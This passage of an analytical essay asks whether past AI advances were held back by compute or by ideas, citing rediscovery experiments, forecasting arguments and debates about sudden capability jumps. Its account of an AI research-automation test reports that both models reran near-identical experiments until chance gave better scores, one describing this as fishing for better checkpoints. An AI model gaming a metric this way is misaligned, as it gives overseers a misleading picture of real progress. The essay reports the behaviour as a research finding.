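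Residual connections support Sutskever's reading best. In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network with 138 adjustable weights to separate points on two interlocking spirals. They connected each layer directly to all the later ones. These shortcuts had weights of their own, unlike those in a modern residual network. They solved the spirals problem, but few people cared about it. Shortcuts are most useful in networks with many layers, such as Sun and Iyyer's 16-layer language model, which failed without them. Training that model would have taken LeCun's 1989 workstation about 190,000 years.

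Even in the case of the residual network, somebody could have combined the existing ideas sooner. The LSTM of 1997 already carried information forward by adding to it rather than replacing it, though from one word to the next instead of from one layer to the next. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied its gates to very deep networks in 2015, a few months before the residual network appeared. By then people had been training eight-layer networks on graphics cards for four years.

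Hindsight makes all three ideas look more neglected than they were. Schmidhuber begins his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) by remarking that some historic events become more important to some people over time. People remember Lang and Witbrock because residual networks succeeded. Nobody has counted the other tricks published in 1988 that looked just as promising and led nowhere, and a researcher of the time would have had to choose among all of them. Combining ideas also takes trial and error, and a faster computer lets a researcher test more combinations that fail.

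The digit reader falls between the two interpretations. Most of Karpathy's improvement came from methods that people had already published in some form by 1989, and showing that they helped on postal digits would have taken weeks on one machine. For small problems like this one, the delay came more from the failure to combine known methods than from a shortage of compute. The shortage mattered more for deep networks and language models, because most laboratories could not afford an experiment large enough to be convincing.

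### Experiments on rediscovery

We can't rerun history, so the best evidence would come from people or programs that have to find a known method without having seen it. Hernandez and Brown considered something like this in a footnote. They had first wanted to ask what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but nobody can observe that. They wrote that a substitute would be to recruit smart physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning and have them work on the problems without access to modern results, but they judged that this would be very expensive.

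A cheaper version could use the digit reader. One group of outsiders would get ordinary laptops and another would get laptops slowed down 2,880 times, so that 23 passes took three days. If both groups reached a similar error rate after a year, machine time was not the limit in 1989. Suitable people would be hard to find, because anyone who has used a chatbot knows that neural networks can work extremely well, and Dynomight's remembered sentence shows how much that knowledge helps on its own.

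AI models can stand in for the outsiders if the method is newer than their training data. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI ran such a test, InnovationEval, which they describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They chose a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on this technique. Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours but no internet access, and told it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

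By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

If the GPUs were H100s running at 30% utilization, each model had about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, some eighty times what the transformer team used for its published experiments. So a capable searcher with plenty of compute can still miss a method that people found, which counts against the view that a search needs only compute. This evidence covers only one technique and two models, and it doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a good researcher has ideas but no machine to test them on.

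Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement the technique and gave up after several negative experiments. A researcher in 1995 might likewise have abandoned neural networks after a few bad results, even with the right idea. This also weakens the thought experiment about sending the transformer paper back to 2008, since knowing the technique did not guarantee that the models could make it work.

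AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

Models do better on tasks with a clear score and quick runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, and in every run they shortened training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable 5 contributed new ideas on the same task, which suggests that when experiments take very little compute, what gets found depends on the quality of the researcher.

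None of these tests varied the compute, so they can't show how much the search for a method depends on it. The same model could attempt Owen and Bye's task with 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours, several times at each level. If the share of the human gain it recovered rose steeply with the budget, Branwen's account, in which more compute allows more failed attempts, would look right. If the share stayed near 15% at every budget, extra machines would not have been enough to produce the idea.

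## What the demonstrations imply for forecasts of AI

Forecasters care whether more computing leads researchers to new methods, because hardware is far easier to predict than discovery. Kurzweil, Moravec and Legg all forecast AI by extrapolating the price of computing. Their argument depends on computing getting cheaper at a steady rate, a breakthrough needing a roughly known amount of it, and researchers finding the method soon after they can afford that amount. A forecaster who accepts these assumptions can estimate the date of a breakthrough from the price trend.

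### Reading a date off a price curve

The steady fall in the price of computing is the safest of these assumptions, and the demonstrations give no reason to doubt it. The amount of computing a breakthrough needs is much less certain, because it depends on the method. nanochat's January recipe matched GPT-2's score with about 23 times fewer operations. If budgets stay the same and a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year, hardware progress would take 12 years to make up that difference. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as those of notable models have done, it would take a little over two years. Not knowing the future method therefore adds little error to forecast dates while spending rises quickly, but much more once spending stops rising.

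A forecaster also has to guess how much someone will pay to train a model. Training GPT-2 would have cost about $22 million on BlueGene/L in 2005, and OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019. Someone who knew in 2000 that a useful text generator would take 10^21 FLOP to train could reasonably have forecast either 2005 or 2019.

The demonstrations give the least support to the assumption that researchers find the method promptly. Suitable graphics cards and photographs for AlexNet existed in 2009, three years before anyone combined them. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's method and demonstrations of it that a minicomputer could have handled. Delays like these make a forecast date taken from a price curve too early. A better method can make the date too late, because the breakthrough then needs less computing than the forecaster assumed.

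Few people now think that hardware or ideas set the pace alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines them in one formula:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times the compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast, ten times the labor makes it 3.5 times as fast, and both together make it ten times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are uncertain, but this kind of relationship may explain why hardware trends have forecast AI fairly well. The number of researchers and their computing power have grown together since 2012, so forecasts based on compute alone also reflected the growth in labor.

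### When an idea arrives late

Chipmakers keep building faster machines for other customers while an AI idea remains undiscovered. Whoever discovers it can skip the small training runs and use that hardware at once, so AI abilities may jump within months instead of rising over years. Writers on AI call the unused stock of hardware a compute overhang.

The formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted implies that a transformer needs about 180 times less compute than an LSTM on a budget of 10^21 FLOP. If the transformer had arrived five years later, with budgets still growing 4.1-fold a year, the budget would have been about 1,200 times larger and the formula would give a saving of about 1,300-fold. Both savings estimates lie far beyond the data behind the formula, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change in savings than to its size.

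In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this case with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected AI to develop more gradually. Christiano thought large jumps happen in small fields, where a small team can find something everyone else has missed. As a field grows, more people look for each improvement, and any single improvement adds less to what others already have. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and that the size of jump needed to surprise him was shrinking every year.

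He conceded that the transformer counted against his argument. The 2017 paper seemed to show a 100-fold saving for English-to-German translation and a 10-fold saving for English-to-French. (A reader who recalculated the savings from the paper's results got anything from no speedup to more than 300-fold, depending on the method.) But he doubted that the idea could have stayed undiscovered for long. By 2017 researchers were already using attention together with LSTMs, and he described the transformer as what remains when the LSTM is taken out. Anyone imagining a world without transformers in 2022 would have to explain why nobody had tried removing the LSTM.

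Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that each family of methods eventually stops benefiting from more compute, and progress then waits for a new family. He guessed that the methods in use before the transformer would have failed or leveled off at the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. One reader of the exchange went further, arguing that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because larger ones stopped improving. Without the transformer, the reader argued, the field would have stalled and the surplus of hardware would have grown every year. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of advanced AI to the Wright brothers' airplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He thought that trends in travel would not have helped anyone predict it.

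Christiano replied to the reader that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done instead. He agreed that a sudden jump would follow if researchers had 10^30 FLOP to spend on methods that stop improving at 10^25 FLOP, and somebody then found a method more than ten times as efficient. He didn't think the transformer was such a case.

Christiano's view fits the transformer better than Yudkowsky's. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about fivefold in a run that one Pentium 4 could finish in a month, so a small experiment was enough to reveal it. The transformer also came only three years after attention. Yudkowsky's scenario is more plausible for a method that performs worse than the alternatives at every scale people can run. Nobody would have much reason to pursue such a method until hardware far exceeded what it needed.

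Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the exchange, proposed a bet on whether performance would break upward from its trend. Five years later she co-wrote a paper about a similar break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Measures of what the models can do did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A trend over time can't separate the effect of a new idea from that of bigger runs or better text, so neither man can yet claim the result as support for his view.

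### Byrnes's two schools

The size of a jump also depends on how long people take to make a new approach efficient. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought about this. One holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and stay there until somebody changes the approach. The other holds that any approach can be improved by orders of magnitude, but that finding those improvements takes thousands of person-years.

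If a new approach can get close to its limit quickly, a small team could have it there within months and then use the whole hardware surplus to run it. If getting there requires a long search, the first version will be poor, and everyone else will have years to copy it or prepare for it.

Byrnes leans toward the view that each approach reaches its ceiling quickly. He thinks language models support this, since he credits learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He calls the analogy weak evidence and says he hasn't checked image recognition, where the record looks less favorable to his view. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction in training compute there over seven years, from many separate changes. Byrnes could reply that some of these changes, such as residual connections, were new approaches.

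He also expects a future kind of AI that would not depend on training data the way language models do and would need very little compute to train. His inspiration is the human brain, which reaches adult competence on the experience of one childhood. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a rough guess, twenty years of life take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run, and Titan could have done it in about three years at a quarter of its peak speed. By this estimate, the hardware has been available for more than a decade. Training with so little compute would also let researchers test ideas quickly, which is another reason he expects them to reach the ceiling soon.

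A critic would answer that a childhood corresponds only to the final training run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's wiring and learning rules, and engineers would have to find some equivalent. They might need far less computing than evolution did, but nobody knows how much less.

Other critics dispute Byrnes's reading of language models. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to him, compares DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, Gopher reached the same scores with about a tenth of the compute, and no method described in the Gopher paper obviously explains why. If the comparison is sound, DeepMind had know-how that cut compute about tenfold and that other competent teams still lacked two years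 later, which is hard to reconcile with progress quickly reaching a ceiling. But the comparison covers only one test, and better training text might explain the gap as well as better algorithms.

### If spending cannot keep rising

A late idea produces a sudden jump in capability only if there is already spare hardware to run it on. Brown and Fogelson, in their MIT FutureTech analysis, suggest that developers have been using up this spare capacity since 2012. In their account, decades of cheaper hardware brought modern AI close enough that a burst of spending could make it possible, and that spending can't keep growing at its present rate.

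They see three possible futures. In the first, investment needs to grow by only a few more powers of ten to get from today's models to transformative AI, meaning AI that brings dramatic and lasting economic growth, and companies reach it before investors lose patience. In the second, transformative AI is further away, but AI earns enough for spending to keep rising as fast as its returns. In the third and most pessimistic, larger models earn less than they cost, companies stop scaling up, and progress depends on chips getting cheaper, which takes decades. Progress slows in the second and third futures.

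Brown and Fogelson calculate that if spending on training kept growing as it has, a frontier model would cost more than the world's annual output by 2040. That implies growth of about 2.7-fold a year from their figure of $105 million for a run today. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At fourfold growth a year, its annual spending would reach the world's current annual output in less than six years.

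The compute used for training runs cannot keep growing 4.1-fold a year indefinitely, but the arithmetic does not show whether a breakthrough will come before that growth ends. Once growth slows to 30% a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years instead of 20 months.

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, as Brown and Fogelson argue, a slowdown in spending would slow that progress too. Evidence from Anthropic only partly supports their argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

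The two statements are compatible if compute now matters more for finding ideas than for the final training run. At Brown and Fogelson's price, Anthropic's spending in that quarter would have paid for about 95 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Some of the money goes to serving customers, but the rest could still pay for many experiments. Kaplan's statement is therefore poor evidence that ideas can be found without hardware. It is better evidence that the size of the largest training run has become a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

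Progress might also continue on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems took over improving algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines whether that could set off runaway growth. Scale-dependent methods, which save more compute in larger runs, make it less likely. In his hypothetical example, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25 FLOP. A company that finds the method and then enlarges its runs will record the larger gain, but with fixed compute it would have achieved only the smaller one. Forecasts that extend the recorded rate of progress into a period of fixed compute will therefore be too high.

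Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare each model with one only months or a year older. In another hypothetical example, the new methods save about 3.3-fold at the new model's size and 2.5-fold at the old one's. He asks companies to publish the real figures, which would be better evidence than his guess.

### Whether secrecy slows rivals

Dynomight draws a policy lesson from Gold Island. If people in 2005 mainly lacked the knowledge that language models would work, then a company that demonstrates a new system tells its rivals the most useful thing, which is that it can be done, and they will invest at once. Dynomight therefore doubts that keeping a system's details secret does much for safety, and writes that "the most dangerous thing is the demo". One exception would be a company so far ahead, and charging so little, that nobody else bothered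 to compete, but Dynomight sees no sign of this. Each new demonstration has drawn in more investment, and secret details have soon turned up in free programs.

Some evidence on how fast followers catch up fits this. The standard estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, including the training that follows text prediction. Distillation may account for part of this fall, though, and it requires access to a model's answers as well as knowledge that the model exists.

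Developers act as if the details matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, decided to publish his company's loss figures despite a similar worry that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The Gopher comparison also suggests that unpublished know-how can be worth a lot.

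People learn most from a demonstration when they don't believe the thing can be done, as was the case with large language models before GPT-3. Companies that already spend billions of dollars on AI learn much less from another impressive system, so the technical details are probably more useful to them now than in 2019.

### Generalizing from famous successes

Researchers picked the digit reader, AlexNet and GPT-2 because all three succeeded. Each has a recipe that works, so the only open question is when a machine could first have run it, and that date cannot be later than the year it was first run. The method can therefore find ideas that came later than the hardware allowed, but it cannot find ideas that nobody has had yet or ideas that came before the hardware was ready, most of which have no famous result to re-run.

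The delay also depends on the size of the system chosen. BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 fourteen years before OpenAI did. GPT-3 came only a year after GPT-2 but took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken BlueGene/L 36 years at full speed. Titan could have trained GPT-3 in about a year and a half at a quarter of its peak speed, so the longest plausible delay for GPT-3 is eight years. People tend to choose systems small enough to rebuild on a laptop or fit onto one old supercomputer, which makes the typical delay look longer than it was.

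The cases also belong to one line of work. AlexNet was a much larger version of the kind of network LeCun built, and Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and GPT-2. If the field overlooked neural networks for a reason that affected every case, forecasters should not count the delays as separate pieces of evidence.

Technologies outside AI provide more cases, but they are less similar. In the 2021 exchange, the people who expected gradual progress cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had looked for sudden leaps in technologies such as ships and bridges and found few. Yudkowsky replied that bridges have nothing to do with AI. Barnett's 36 innovations are closer to the subject, but he chose them because successful models use them.

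A fairer sample would start from a list not sorted by outcome, such as every method presented at one conference in 1990. For each method, researchers would work out how much compute it took to show the method's value, and how long people waited after they could afford that much. Most of the methods would probably turn out to have no value at any scale. The famous cases show that an idea can be a decade overdue, but not how often that happens or whether it is happening now.
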